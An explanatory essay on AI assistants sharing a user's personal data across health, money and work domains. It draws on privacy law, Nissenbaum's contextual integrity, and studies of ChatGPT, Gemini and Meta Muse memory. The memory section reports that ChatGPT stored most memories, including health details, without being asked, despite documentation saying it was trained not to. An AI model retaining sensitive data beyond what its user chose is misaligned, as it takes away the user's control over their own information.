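# Sharing Personal Data Between AI Assistants: Joined-Up Care, Purpose Limitation and Privacy

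## One person, several assistants, and rules that keep data apart

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers a person's questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Some assistants serve one part of life, such as health, money or work, and others will talk about anything. Most have a memory, which is stored information about the user that the assistant can use in later conversations. In *It’s (Getting) Personal*, a brief for the US Center for Democracy & Technology, Princess Sampson and Miranda Bogen (2025) explain that the developer saves chat logs, summaries of them, or single details such as the names of family members, and a tool outside the model later supplies these to it. Sampson and Bogen expect developers to seek increasingly sensitive information as they personalise their products further.

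A person who uses several AI assistants has a separate memory with each, and these memories can be pooled. Pooling means making personal data held by or for one assistant available to another, whether through a common store, a connection or a message. The argument for pooling is that problems in one part of a person's life often start in another. The argument against it is an old rule of data-protection law that information given for one purpose should not be used for another. This is also a common expectation among people who have never read the law.

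Some products already pool personal data by design. In *What AI "remembers" about you is privacy's next frontier*, Joshi and Bogen observe that people ask a single agent to draft an email to the boss, give medical advice and budget for holiday gifts. Most agents, they write, put all of this data in one unstructured repository, even though context, purpose or permissions may once have kept it apart. Such a product is an integrating assistant, meaning one that can draw on data from several domains of a person's life. A domain is a part of life with its own expectations about information.

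### Maya

Maya, a fictional person, has bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of depression and mania (abnormally high mood and energy). She takes lithium to keep her mood stable. She uses five assistants. The first looks after her health and keeps her medication schedule. The second monitors her bank account. Her employer provides the third, which manages her shifts and work email. The fourth plans her exercise and meals. The fifth is a general companion that she talks to about everything else, and it can read her private messages.

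Six facts about her matter, and each starts out in one place.

| Fact | Assistant that holds it | Another assistant that could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Her diagnosis | Health | Companion, when her mood changes |
| Her lithium | Health | Fitness and food |
| A burst of spending | Money | Health, as a possible sign of mania |
| Her night shifts | Work | Health, because of lost sleep |
| Her job search | Companion | Money, to plan for a gap in income |
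| Her sister's illness | Companion, from a message the sister sent | Health, as family history |

Maya's lithium is safe only within a narrow range in the blood, and dehydration or a sharp cut in salt can push the level too high. A fitness assistant with no record that she takes it might suggest long summer runs and a low-salt diet, which would be ordinary advice for most people but risky for her. With that record, it could warn her or refer her to her doctor before she changes anything.

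Now suppose that Maya's diagnosis reaches the work assistant. A manager who sees it could pass her over for promotion or start treating an ordinary bad day as a symptom. Maya might still want to tell her employer, perhaps to get off night shifts, but a shared memory takes away her choice of when to do so and whom to tell.

Her sister's illness is awkward for a different reason, which is that the sister is a third party, someone who is not the user but whose data an assistant handles. She wrote to Maya and may not know that a companion program reads Maya's messages.

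### Two principles and their origin

Two principles of modern data-protection law bear directly on pooling. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for stated purposes and not to use it later in ways incompatible with them. Data minimisation requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what those purposes need. Both principles bind the controller, the legal term for whoever decides why and how to process personal data. The company behind Maya's health assistant is probably the controller of her medication schedule. If it collected the schedule to remind her of doses, she could invoke purpose limitation if it passed the schedule to an insurer, and data minimisation if it also asked for her bank statements.

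The principles grew out of concern about government computers, which led an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) to begin studying automated record-keeping in the spring of 1972. Many members felt no urgency at first, and some were enthusiastic about large data networks, but after hearing more than 100 witnesses they agreed on a federal code of fair information practice. HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) set out the code's five principles. Nobody should keep a secret system of personal records. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how organisations use it, and they should be able to correct it. Organisations should make sure that their data is reliable and take precautions against misuse. The remaining principle, the forerunner of purpose limitation, is that people must have a way to stop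 information obtained for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.

The committee worried most about linkage. Americans feared that someone would use the Social Security number to assemble dossiers from fragments in scattered systems. The members thought this was technically harder than most laymen realised. They advised that the danger of inappropriate linkage would be small with strong safeguards, but that there was a strong case for discouraging it until those safeguards existed. Linkage has since become much easier technically. An integrating assistant needs no universal number to match Maya's records, because she has signed in to each system herself.

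The same volume contains the argument for linking. In his foreword, Caspar Weinberger, then the department's secretary, complained that fragmented social services dealt with people's problems as if they could be neatly compartmentalised, "that is, as if they were not people". He wanted agencies to cooperate more closely, but conceded that this could mean more centralised records, a prospect he called a double-edged sword. Maya's fitness assistant, which gives advice that would be sensible for someone else but not for her, is a small example of the fragmentation he described.

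An international version followed on 23 September 1980, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data*. They are now the foundation of most national data-protection laws, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Data Protection Principles for the 21st Century*. HEW's committee wanted consent for any other purpose, but the OECD guidelines permit a further use that is "not incompatible" with the original one, provided that the controller specifies the new purpose at each change. Much of the argument about assistants now depends on what those two words mean. The guidelines are also the root of data minimisation, because they require personal data to be relevant to the purposes for which it will be used. The OECD (2013) kept that requirement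 when it revised the text.

The fullest account of the dangers of pooling personal data is the West German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*, which ruled on citizens' complaints about the Census Act of 1982. The Act required every resident to answer questions about household, income source, religion and work. It also let officials compare the answers with the civil registers and correct the registers from them, and it let statistical offices pass individual records, without names, to ministries and municipalities. The court upheld the questions, subject to extra safeguards, but struck down the provisions for reusing the answers.

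The judges wrote that integrated information systems can compile data from many places into "partial or practically complete personality profiles", and that the person concerned then lacks sufficient control over whether the profile is accurate or what others do with it. They reasoned that people who cannot tell who knows what about them will begin to adjust their behaviour, and gave the example of a citizen who stays away from a political assembly because the authorities might record who attended. On a smaller scale, Maya may avoid asking her companion for help with a job application if she is unsure whether her employer's assistant can see the conversation.

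The judges concluded from this that, once machines can link data, nobody can assume that any item is insignificant. Whether an item is sensitive depends on what others can join it to and what they want it for. For example, Maya's rota shows her night shifts and her bank statement shows her card payments. Neither alone would suggest a manic episode, but anyone who saw both beside a lithium prescription would have grounds to suspect one.

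The Federal Constitutional Court therefore required the legislator to specify the purposes of compulsory collection precisely, and to limit the data to what those purposes need. It ruled out storing identifiable data for purposes still to be decided, with an exception for statistics, whose uses nobody can list beforehand. General assistant memory closely resembles what the court ruled out, since it stores details because they might be useful some day. But the judges expressly limited their ruling to what a state may force people to disclose, and Maya chose at least four of her five assistants. The court also held that nobody has absolute control over "their" data, because personal information, such as the sister's message, reflects social life and does not belong to one person alone.

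All three texts assume that somebody can name a purpose in advance. New America's *AI Agents and Memory*, a policy brief from a US think tank, argues that AI agents break this assumption. Agents recombine data from many services to meet whatever the user asks, so the brief calls it nearly impossible to define the purposes beforehand. It adds that minimisation becomes hard to audit when memory is spread over many tools. This seems right for an open-ended companion but overstated for the lithium flow, since "to check exercise and diet advice against her medication" is a good purpose and takes one line to write.

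### Contextual integrity

Both of Maya's flows are suspect under purpose limitation and minimisation, because both carry health data away from the assistant that collected it. Yet most people would probably welcome the first and resent the second. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), explains the difference. It holds that privacy means information flowing in line with the norms of the context it came from. The theory builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's picture of society as separate spheres. Its early form had norms of appropriateness, which cover what information belongs in a context, and norms of distribution, which cover where that information may travel. Michael Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, illustrates the first kind with a visit to the doctor, where it is appropriate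 to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary.

In a later and more exact statement, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) describes every flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information passes, such as with consent, in confidence, under legal compulsion or for money. Maya's two flows have the following parameters.

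| Parameter | Lithium to the fitness assistant | Diagnosis to the work assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Health assistant | Health assistant |
| Recipient | Fitness assistant, in the role of a coach | Work assistant, and through it her employer |
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
| Type of information | A medication | A psychiatric diagnosis |
| Condition of transmission | With her consent and in confidence | Automatic, without her knowledge |

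A description that leaves out any of the five is incomplete. Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments she ran with Kirsten Martin, in which people were sensitive to all five and read the same practice differently when the description omitted one. "Health data left the health app" is incomplete in this sense, and it fits both columns of the table.

There is no settled norm yet for what one assistant may tell another, so the table alone cannot settle the question. For new flows, Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of existing norms, then compares old and new by their effects on the interests of the people involved, on ethical and political values, and on the purposes of the context. The last comparison matters a lot in medicine, because patients who fear that their information will reach the wrong people may lie to their doctors or stay away, and healthcare then fails at its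 purpose. If Maya thought her employer might read her health assistant's records, she would have reason to stop telling it about missed doses. The lithium flow, by contrast, helps keep her well, and it resembles the familiar case of a client telling a trainer about a medical condition.

The items in the first column can reveal further information. Doctors prescribe lithium mainly for mood disorders, so a fitness company that receives the name of the drug can guess the diagnosis. Nissenbaum describes this as moving up a "data food chain". Someone derives higher-order information from lower-order information, and the norms that covered the original item may be too weak for the inference. The fitness company may therefore learn more than Maya agreed to share when she consented to disclose a medication.

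Contextual integrity, unlike secrecy, has no presumption against sharing. Nissenbaum rejects definitions that equate privacy with stopping information flows or minimising data, partly because they make privacy look like something to trade away whenever sharing is useful. On her account, Maya gives up no privacy when her fitness assistant receives the information about lithium on proper terms. This account is clearer, but people can still disagree about which terms are proper. Nissenbaum grants that entrenched norms may simply be the ones that suited the powerful.

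The difference from the legal purpose test is subtler. In that test, the controller writes down the purpose and has good reason to write it broadly. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, quotes companies that asked for this freedom in response to an American privacy proposal. AT&T, for example, wanted to describe its uses in broad categories such as "for marketing purposes". She argues that a context should mean a social domain like healthcare, rather than a technical platform or a company's business model. If one company ran all five of Maya's assistants and the platform counted as the context, her diagnosis could pass from the health assistant to the work assistant without leaving its context.

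The purpose test has its own advantage because it covers how data is used. The five parameters describe only the transfer, not what the recipient does afterwards, so a fitness company could properly receive information about Maya's lithium and then use it to choose advertisements. Nissenbaum reports that her collaborator Anupam Datta has pressed her to add use as a sixth parameter, and that company takeovers increasingly persuade her he is right. If the firm behind Maya's money assistant bought the firm behind her health assistant, it would acquire her medication record, even if the law had barred the two firms from exchanging it the day before the takeover.

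## How information passes from one assistant to another

Nissenbaum's parameters describe a transfer from a sender to a recipient, but it can be hard to identify a transfer inside an AI product. If a single company ran Maya's companion and her money assistant, and both read from the same memory, she could mention a job interview to the companion on Monday and find it reflected in her budget on Thursday, without either program sending the other a message.

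### From a conversation to an answer

The language model inside an assistant does not change when a person talks to it, so software outside the model condenses conversations into items and stores them. When a new request arrives, the software searches these items and adds the ones it selects to the text the model reads before answering.

ChatGPT users now have less control over the first of these steps. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the April 2024 memory as a list of items that ChatGPT saved during conversations, relying on strong cues such as an instruction to remember a trip. A year later OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reads across many past chats and builds a picture of the user. The 2026 version is based on that process. It picks up details that the user mentioned only in passing and updates them over time, so that a planned trip to Singapore becomes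 a past one. Maya might therefore never see "takes lithium" being saved, because the system could infer it from a month of chats about blood tests.

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the contents of the older kind of list. Its data came from 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had each held at least 100 conversations. They obtained their histories using their right of access under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), then donated them. Sixty-five of the users had stored memories, 2,050 in all.

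Only 84 of those memories (4%) followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT initiated the other 96%, which fits poorly with OpenAI's description of a system that relied on strong cues. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they will have missed some phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

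About 7% of the memories contained special category data, which EU and UK law protects more strictly and which includes data on health, religion, politics and sexual life. Health appeared in 61% of these entries. Of the 65 people, 35 had at least one memory containing special category data, even though, according to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive details unless asked. These figures are approximate because another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time on a test sample.

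The same model labelled 28% of memories as containing personal data of any kind. That figure is surely too low in law, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person, which covers nearly everything in a named user's memory. Perhaps more telling, 52% of entries recorded something about the person's state of mind, such as a desire or a fear of failure. Many such details fall outside the special categories, though Maya might mind having them disclosed more than her address. Invented details were a smaller problem, since 84% of entries came directly from what the user had said.

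The next step is retrieval, and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) describes how Google does it. Gemini 3 can take in about a million tokens (short pieces of text) at once, but one person's emails and photos often exceed that by orders of magnitude. Google therefore uses "context packing", in which software searches the person's data, picks out the parts that seem useful and condenses them to fit. Part of the search compares meanings rather than exact words, so a question about tiredness could bring back Maya's night shifts, her lithium and her sister's illness.

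Relevance is a poor substitute for Nissenbaum's norms. The sister's illness is highly relevant to a question about Maya's health, so a good search engine ought to find it. But a relevance score doesn't indicate whether the sister would accept her message being used to answer that question.

Finally, the selected items enter the model's input beside the question. Developers can instruct the model to use an item for one purpose only, but the item can still affect the rest of the answer because nothing separates it from the other text. Venkatachary lists cases of what Google calls "tunnel vision". In one, a user's liking for coffee shops dominates the itinerary for a trip to Australia. In another, an email about a job leads the model to answer every question as if the user were a software engineer. A later section covers benchmarks that measure how often this happens.

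OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant may also use stored details to word web searches, so they can travel beyond its answers. For instance, it may add a dietary preference when it looks for a restaurant. ChatGPT can list the chats, files or emails behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may be incomplete. If Maya received an oddly cautious answer about a loan, she might not be able to tell whether her diagnosis had influenced it.

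### Four routes between assistants

Everything described so far can happen inside one assistant. Pooling lets the software search more data, and it can happen in four ways.

| Route | Who holds the data | Probable controller | Where separation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's account-wide memory | The provider | The provider | One memory or search covers every subject |
| Connections to outside services | The service, plus the assistant's provider for whatever it fetches | Each company for its own copy | One permission opens a whole mailbox or account |
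| Messages between agents | The sending and receiving companies | Each company for its own copy | The sender discloses more than the task needs |
| A record that the user holds | The user, or a host she chooses | Each company whose assistant reads it, and possibly the host | An assistant copies what it reads into its own memory |

The third column is based on the general definition of a controller, but particular contracts can change the result. Maya's employer, for example, decides what her work assistant is for, so the employer is probably the controller. The software supplier would then be a processor, meaning a firm that handles data on a controller's instructions.

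The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has begun to take a position on consumer agents (assistants that carry out tasks by themselves). Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) says that Meta, like any organisation that develops or deploys an agent, is responsible for the agent's full compliance with data-protection law. But Malcolm (2026), in the ICO blog post *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, accepts that these products raise new questions about how the law applies, and promises guidance in spring 2027.

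### One provider's memory

Google's Personal Intelligence, launched in January 2026, draws on Gmail, Photos, Search, YouTube and past Gemini chats. Before that, as Venkatachary recounts, a person who wanted flight details from an email had to open Gmail or tag it in a request. This was inconvenient, but the person chose which source to use each time. Now the user connects apps once, and Gemini selects which ones to search. The connections are off by default. By August 2026 Google was offering the feature, still in beta, to adults with personal accounts in most of the world, but not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK or Nigeria.

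ChatGPT's memory has a similar reach. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail. OpenAI does offer project-only memory, which confines what ChatGPT learns in one project to the chats in that project. When Anthropic gave its Claude assistant a memory in 2025, it similarly created a separate one for each project. These separations work only if the user thinks to set them up, and they depend on how the user sorts chats into projects. If Maya had a project called "Getting my life in order", information about her debts and her medication would probably end up in the same memory.

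OpenAI initially kept a stricter barrier around health information, but later removed it. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) described the service in January as storing health chats, files and memories in a separate space. ChatGPT could use context from ordinary chats in that space, but could not use health information outside it. Maya's health chats could therefore have taken account of her night shifts, but a chat about her career could not have drawn on her diagnosis. The drawback was that if she had asked about running in an ordinary chat, the answer would not have taken account of her lithium either.

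OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), published in July, reports that more than 70% of health-related conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated health space, often because health came up in the middle of something else. For example, someone planning meals might want ChatGPT to consider a food allergy. OpenAI therefore made connected health data available in all chats, with the user's permission. The 70% figure comes from OpenAI's own early testing. It is good evidence that people do not sort their questions by domain, but weaker evidence that they want their medical records available in every chat, because a person can ask about a recipe without having thought about records.

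The default permissions soon loosened too. In July ChatGPT asked by default before using connected medical records or Apple Health data. Since September, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting, which starts at "Allow low-risk actions". The options, from strictest to loosest, are "Always ask", "Allow read actions", "Allow low-risk actions" and "Allow all actions", so the default presumably lets ChatGPT consult the records without asking. Users can switch back to "Always ask".

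The service is open only to users in the United States. ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced records, but it can create them from conversations that use those records, so the separation is weaker than it sounds. If Maya asked why her latest lithium level was high, her use of the drug could pass from the record into the conversation and then into her general memory. If she disconnected the clinic, OpenAI would delete the synced record within 30 days, but the conversation would stay until she deleted it, and so might any separate memory saved from it. People who used the January version still have their old chats in a project that keeps the original separation.

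In 2024 Apple announced a different arrangement, called "personal context", in which Siri would draw on messages, mail and calendar entries, with as much of the processing as possible done on the phone. Apple postponed the feature in 2025. This kind of design reduces the data the company holds, but it does not separate information from different parts of a user's life. An assistant on Maya's phone could still use her sister's message in an answer about work.

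### Connections to outside services

When Maya links an assistant to her bank, she normally signs in on the bank's own page. The bank then issues a permission token, a string of characters that the assistant sends with each request instead of her password. The token's scope, such as "read transactions", limits what the assistant can do, and the bank can revoke the token. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, is an open standard for connections like this. A program called a server sits in front of the service and lists the available data and actions, and the assistant requests one of them in a standard format. The 2026 news digest *Apple sues former partner OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent reaches Gmail, Google Calendar, Slack and GitHub through plugins based on MCP.

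Scopes usually follow how a service is built, which has little to do with the divisions in a person's life. A single "read email" scope covers the clinic's appointment letters, the recruiter's reply and the sister's news. Connections can also form chains. Fitness and food apps such as Strava and MyFitnessPal can pass data to Apple Health, where ChatGPT can read it if the user allows. Maya might approve each link for a sensible reason and still not expect her meal data to reach ChatGPT.

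Meta's Muse takes this approach furthest. The agent reached millions of phones within weeks of its American launch in September 2026.

Fox Business' *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* lists email, calendar, payment, health, shopping and smart-home apps among those Muse can use. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) explains that each user's agent runs on its own virtual machine, an isolated computer in the cloud, which also stores the data and credentials for every service the person connects. A second program, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet. This design protects Maya from other people's agents, but it doesn't stop her own agent from using her health data when it works on her finances, because everything sits on one machine. In September, Meta was still planning a version, due later in the year, with an encryption key that only the user would hold.

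Meta's agent Muse became available in the UK in November. *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that the agent works only with the apps users choose, and that they can let it read email without letting it send any. Yet Facebook, Instagram and Threads connect automatically if the user's accounts share an Accounts Center, Meta's tool for managing its accounts together. Users can view, edit and delete what Muse remembers. The setting that lets Meta use their interactions to improve its AI is on by default, although Meta excludes interactions that contain private messages.

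Meta also promises that when Muse finds information in outside sources about non-users, such as Maya's sister, the company will not link it to a Meta account or store it in a form that could reasonably let Meta identify the person. This limits what Meta can learn about the sister, but it does not stop Muse from using her message in an answer to Maya.

Early faults show how such a connection can go wrong. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* cites a Reuters report that one Meta employee received a reminder to answer a relative's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that Muse delivered a message containing random bank balances. Most of the reported problems apparently came from a bug that Meta has since fixed. They occurred during staff testing, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter such faults.

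### Messages between agents and records held by the user

Two assistants from different companies can also exchange messages. Maya's fitness assistant might ask her health assistant whether a low-salt diet is safe for her. The health assistant could send her medication list, or it could reply "not without asking her doctor". The second reply is a brokered answer, which passes on only the conclusion the other assistant needs. A careful reader could still guess at a medical condition from it, but it reveals far less than the list.

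An agent may work out whom to ask, and what to tell them, during the task itself. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), a summary of the ICO's call for evidence in October, notes that the sources and recipients of data can change every time an agent runs. The regulator therefore doubts that one general explanation at the start is enough, but accepts that further prompts during the task would add friction. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) adds that the ICO also worries that an agent could disclose special category data to an unauthorised third party, and that an error could spread along the chain into later decisions. If the health assistant wrongly listed a drug that Maya had stopped taking, the fitness assistant would have no independent way to detect the error.

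OpenAI has a safeguard for a related case. Before ChatGPT takes an action in another plugin that could disclose connected health information, such as sending a training plan to a running partner, further checks compare the disclosure with the user's request. These checks do not control how the recipient later uses the plan.

The remaining route is a portable context record, a store of facts and preferences that the user controls and can open, in part, to different assistants. Maya could let the fitness assistant read her lithium entry and show the work assistant only her preferred hours. Keeping such a record would not normally make her a controller, because EU and UK law exempts purely personal and household activity. The exemption does not cover a company that reads from the record. If the company's assistant has copied the lithium entry into its own memory, closing the record does not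 remove the copy. A later section covers the design of these records.

### Facts that no source held

Pooling data can also produce new information about a person. Suppose Maya's rota shows four night shifts in a row, each ending at six in the morning, and her bank statement shows a burst of card payments in shops at nine, at noon and at three on each of the following days. Neither record mentions sleep, but together they suggest that she has barely slept since the shifts began. Little sleep and heavy spending are both possible signs of mania, so an assistant that also has her diagnosis could infer that a manic episode is starting.

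An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such evidence adds up. Suppose a manic episode is beginning in 20 of 1,000 weeks of Maya's life, and a burst of spending occurs in half of those 20 weeks and in 5% of the other 980. Bursts then occur in 10 manic weeks and 49 ordinary ones, so a burst alone raises the probability of an episode from 2% to about 17%. Now suppose that signs of lost sleep appear in 80% of manic weeks and 10% of ordinary ones. Of the weeks with a burst, 8 manic and about 5 ordinary ones also have signs of lost sleep, so the two signs together raise the probability to about 62%.

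This calculation assumes that spending and lost sleep are unrelated in an ordinary week. That assumption fails for Maya because her job search could cause both. Daytime interviews would keep her awake after night shifts, and she might buy clothes and train tickets for them. Her companion has the information about her job search, but the money and work assistants do not. An assistant that pooled only the bank statement, the rota and the diagnosis could therefore reach a confident but wrong conclusion, and adding the job search would lower its estimate of the risk.

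Google's list of known errors includes simpler mistakes of the same kind. Gemini may treat a receipt as proof that the user kept the purchase, or infer a love of heavy metal from concert tickets that the user bought for a brother. Google says it aims to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though Gemini will discuss them if asked. That rule would prevent some false alarms about Maya, but it would also prevent some correct warnings.

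An assistant can keep an inference after the records behind it are deleted. Google trains its systems partly on the summaries, excerpts and inferences it uses to answer prompts, though not directly on the Gmail inbox. OpenAI's memory summary may leave out details that come from sources it does not display individually. Maya could delete the bank connection and the rota, and her assistant might still treat her as someone who may be unwell. There might be no entry called "mania" for her to find and correct.

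## What an assistant can do better when it knows the rest of a person's life

Maya can come to harm even if none of her assistants makes a mistake. Suppose she follows the summer running plan and low-salt diet from a fitness assistant that has no record that she takes lithium. When her knees start to hurt, her companion suggests ibuprofen, while her health assistant reminds her to take her lithium on time. Each piece of advice is reasonable given the facts its assistant has, but together they could put her in hospital, and none of the assistants has enough information to detect the danger.

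### Why the combination is dangerous

The danger arises because the kidneys handle lithium much as they handle sodium. When the body runs short of salt or water, the kidneys retain more sodium and more lithium. Ibuprofen and most related painkillers, known as non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), can further slow the clearance of lithium from the blood by reducing blood flow through the kidneys. The US prescribing information for lithium lists dehydration, changes in sodium and NSAIDs as risks. Early signs of lithium toxicity include tremor, drowsiness, vomiting and diarrhoea. Vomiting and diarrhoea remove more water and salt from the body, so the lithium level can keep climbing. Blood tests would reveal the rise, but a patient on a stable dose may go months between them.

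Suddenly eating much more salt would not solve the problem, because Maya's kidneys would excrete more lithium and the level in her blood could fall too low to prevent mania. Doctors therefore advise people on lithium to keep their salt and fluid intake steady. To advise Maya correctly, an assistant needs this medical knowledge as well as the fact that she takes lithium.

A better model could not make up for the missing fact. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation*, express this limit mathematically. Let S be the state of the user's life, H everything the assistant has observed, and A the action it takes. Then

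I(S; A) ≤ I(S; H),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. In other words, an assistant can tailor its advice to a person's circumstances only as far as its records reveal them. If nothing in the fitness assistant's records hints at lithium, Maya will get the same plan as an otherwise identical runner who takes no medication. The assistant can still ask her what she takes, because her answer then becomes part of H. The inequality sets only an upper limit, and an assistant may have a fact and make no use of it. Talebirad and colleagues accordingly warn that broader observation does not improve help by itself.

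The other medical link in Maya's case connects her money and work data to her health. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, DSM-5, defines a manic episode as at least a week of abnormally high or irritable mood with increased energy, plus at least three other symptoms (four if the mood is only irritable). The symptoms include a reduced need for sleep and reckless activity such as buying sprees.

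A reduced *need* for sleep means feeling rested after three hours, whereas Maya would feel exhausted after four night shifts and a daytime interview. The rota and the bank statement look the same in both cases, but asking Maya might settle it. Lost sleep can also trigger mania, so her health assistant has reason to consider the night shifts even while she feels well.

### What context does to the quality of advice

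In *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much facts about a person change a model's advice. They assembled 14,000 scenarios, half from Reddit posts and half synthetic, in seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario paired a question with up to ten facts about the person asking, such as age, profession, mental health and current emotion. Six language models answered with and without these facts. GPT-4o, which was always given the facts, then scored each answer for safety from 1 to 5. The average score rose from 2.79 without the facts to 4.00 with them.

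Part of that gain comes from the way it was measured. The score averages sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit with the user's circumstances, and an answer can hardly fit circumstances the assistant doesn't know. Still, GPT-4o's scores followed human ratings closely in a check of 350 cases (a correlation of 0.92), so the gain seems real, though its size is less certain.

In a second experiment, reported in *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro general questions about health and money. Professionals from both fields had written profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability, where high vulnerability meant several compounding problems such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. Another model scored each answer twice on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for the person in the profile. For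 highly vulnerable people, the score fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For people with low vulnerability, it held steady or rose slightly. So generic advice is least safe for people in Maya's position, who also have the most sensitive facts to disclose.

Kempermann and colleagues then added one, three or five of these facts to the question itself. This raised the score for vulnerable users to almost 4, but the generic and personal ratings still differed by about a point. No experts checked the judge's scores, so the exact size of that gap is unreliable.

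The researchers also found that the five facts people said they would be most likely to mention were almost the same as the five that professionals considered most relevant. This weakens the case for automatic pooling, because an assistant has less need to fetch facts from elsewhere if people volunteer them anyway. However, the participants were ranking 14 factors that the researchers had given them. Maya has no such list when she asks for a running plan, and she may not connect a psychiatric drug with salt.

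The best evidence from real use comes from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), which collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. In 5,657 of these, the user had already revealed something lasting about their health or circumstances in an earlier chat. One model compiled such details into a profile, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored ChatGPT's replies with and without seeing it. Gemini rated 29.3% of the conversations high-risk without the profile and 44.9% with it. About a quarter of the conversations it rated low-risk without the profile became high-risk with it.

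Risk ratings changed the most for fitness advice. Without the user's profile, the judge rated it among the safest kinds of conversation, but with the profile, the high-risk share rose by 26 to 30 percentage points in every country. In one case, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting, which risked a hernia because the user had had surgery on the small intestine. Of the conversations rated high-risk without the profile, between 6% and 10% were no longer rated high-risk when the judge had it.

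These are risk scores, and nobody recorded whether any user was hurt. The instructions for the second scoring also let the judge deduct a point for very vulnerable users, which could inflate the difference. The deduction cannot explain the whole difference, because it did not apply to the separate ratings for likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards, and those all worsened too.

It is less clear what would have prevented the bad advice. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that in the high-risk cases they examined, the user had usually already disclosed the crucial fact, and ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user without adding warnings. But their profiles contain everything ChatGPT could have known, which may be more than it received with a given question, since the oldest chats date from 2022, before it had a memory. Some failures probably happened because the fact never reached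 the model, and pooling data could help prevent these. In others, the model had the fact and gave unsafe advice anyway. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) tested for this second kind of failure by giving models the user's profile, and most still performed too poorly for real-world use. Prompting them to reason step by step helped, but not enough.

Poor attention to context is also a problem outside health. In *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, one in ten answers contained potentially problematic or harmful advice, often for this reason.

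The three main studies all used language models as judges, which may value personal detail more than users do. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one answer in each pair drew on their memories. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred the answer with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%, and called the rest ties. When the researchers told the models to bring in personal context whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. Automatic judges chose the personalised answer substantially more often than the users did. Under ordinary instructions, users preferred Claude Opus 5's answers with memory but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without it.

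The researchers chose the questions where memory changed the answer most, so memory probably matters even less for other questions. But the answer a person prefers may not be the safest one. Participants had instructions to leave out sensitive information, and Maya might well prefer a running plan that doesn't mention her kidneys.

### What happened when hospitals shared records

Health services argued over when to share personal information long before AI assistants existed. Dame Fiona Caldicott's 1997 report gave Britain's National Health Service six principles for protecting patient information. By 2013, fear of breaking the rules was stopping some staff from sharing information that would have helped their patients, so her second review that year, *Information: To Share or Not to Share?*, added a seventh principle, that the duty to share information can be as important as the duty to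 protect confidentiality. A 2015 Act requires health and adult social care providers in England to share information unless the person concerned objects or would be likely to object.

The seventh principle concerns professionals who care for the same patient and owe that patient confidentiality. It would support linking Maya's health assistant to her pharmacist. Sharing with a fitness company is harder to justify, because the company has no clinical role and may use the data for other purposes. The principle does not support telling her employer.

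Evidence that shared records make patients healthier is mixed. Rahurkar, Vest and Menachemi (2015) reviewed 27 studies of health information exchange, the electronic transfer of test results, medication lists and similar records between providers. They found some benefit in 57% of the analyses, but of the six studies with strong designs, two found benefits, three found no effect and one found a negative effect. In an updated review by Menachemi and colleagues (2018), the more rigorous studies all reported benefits, such as fewer duplicated procedures, less imaging and lower costs.

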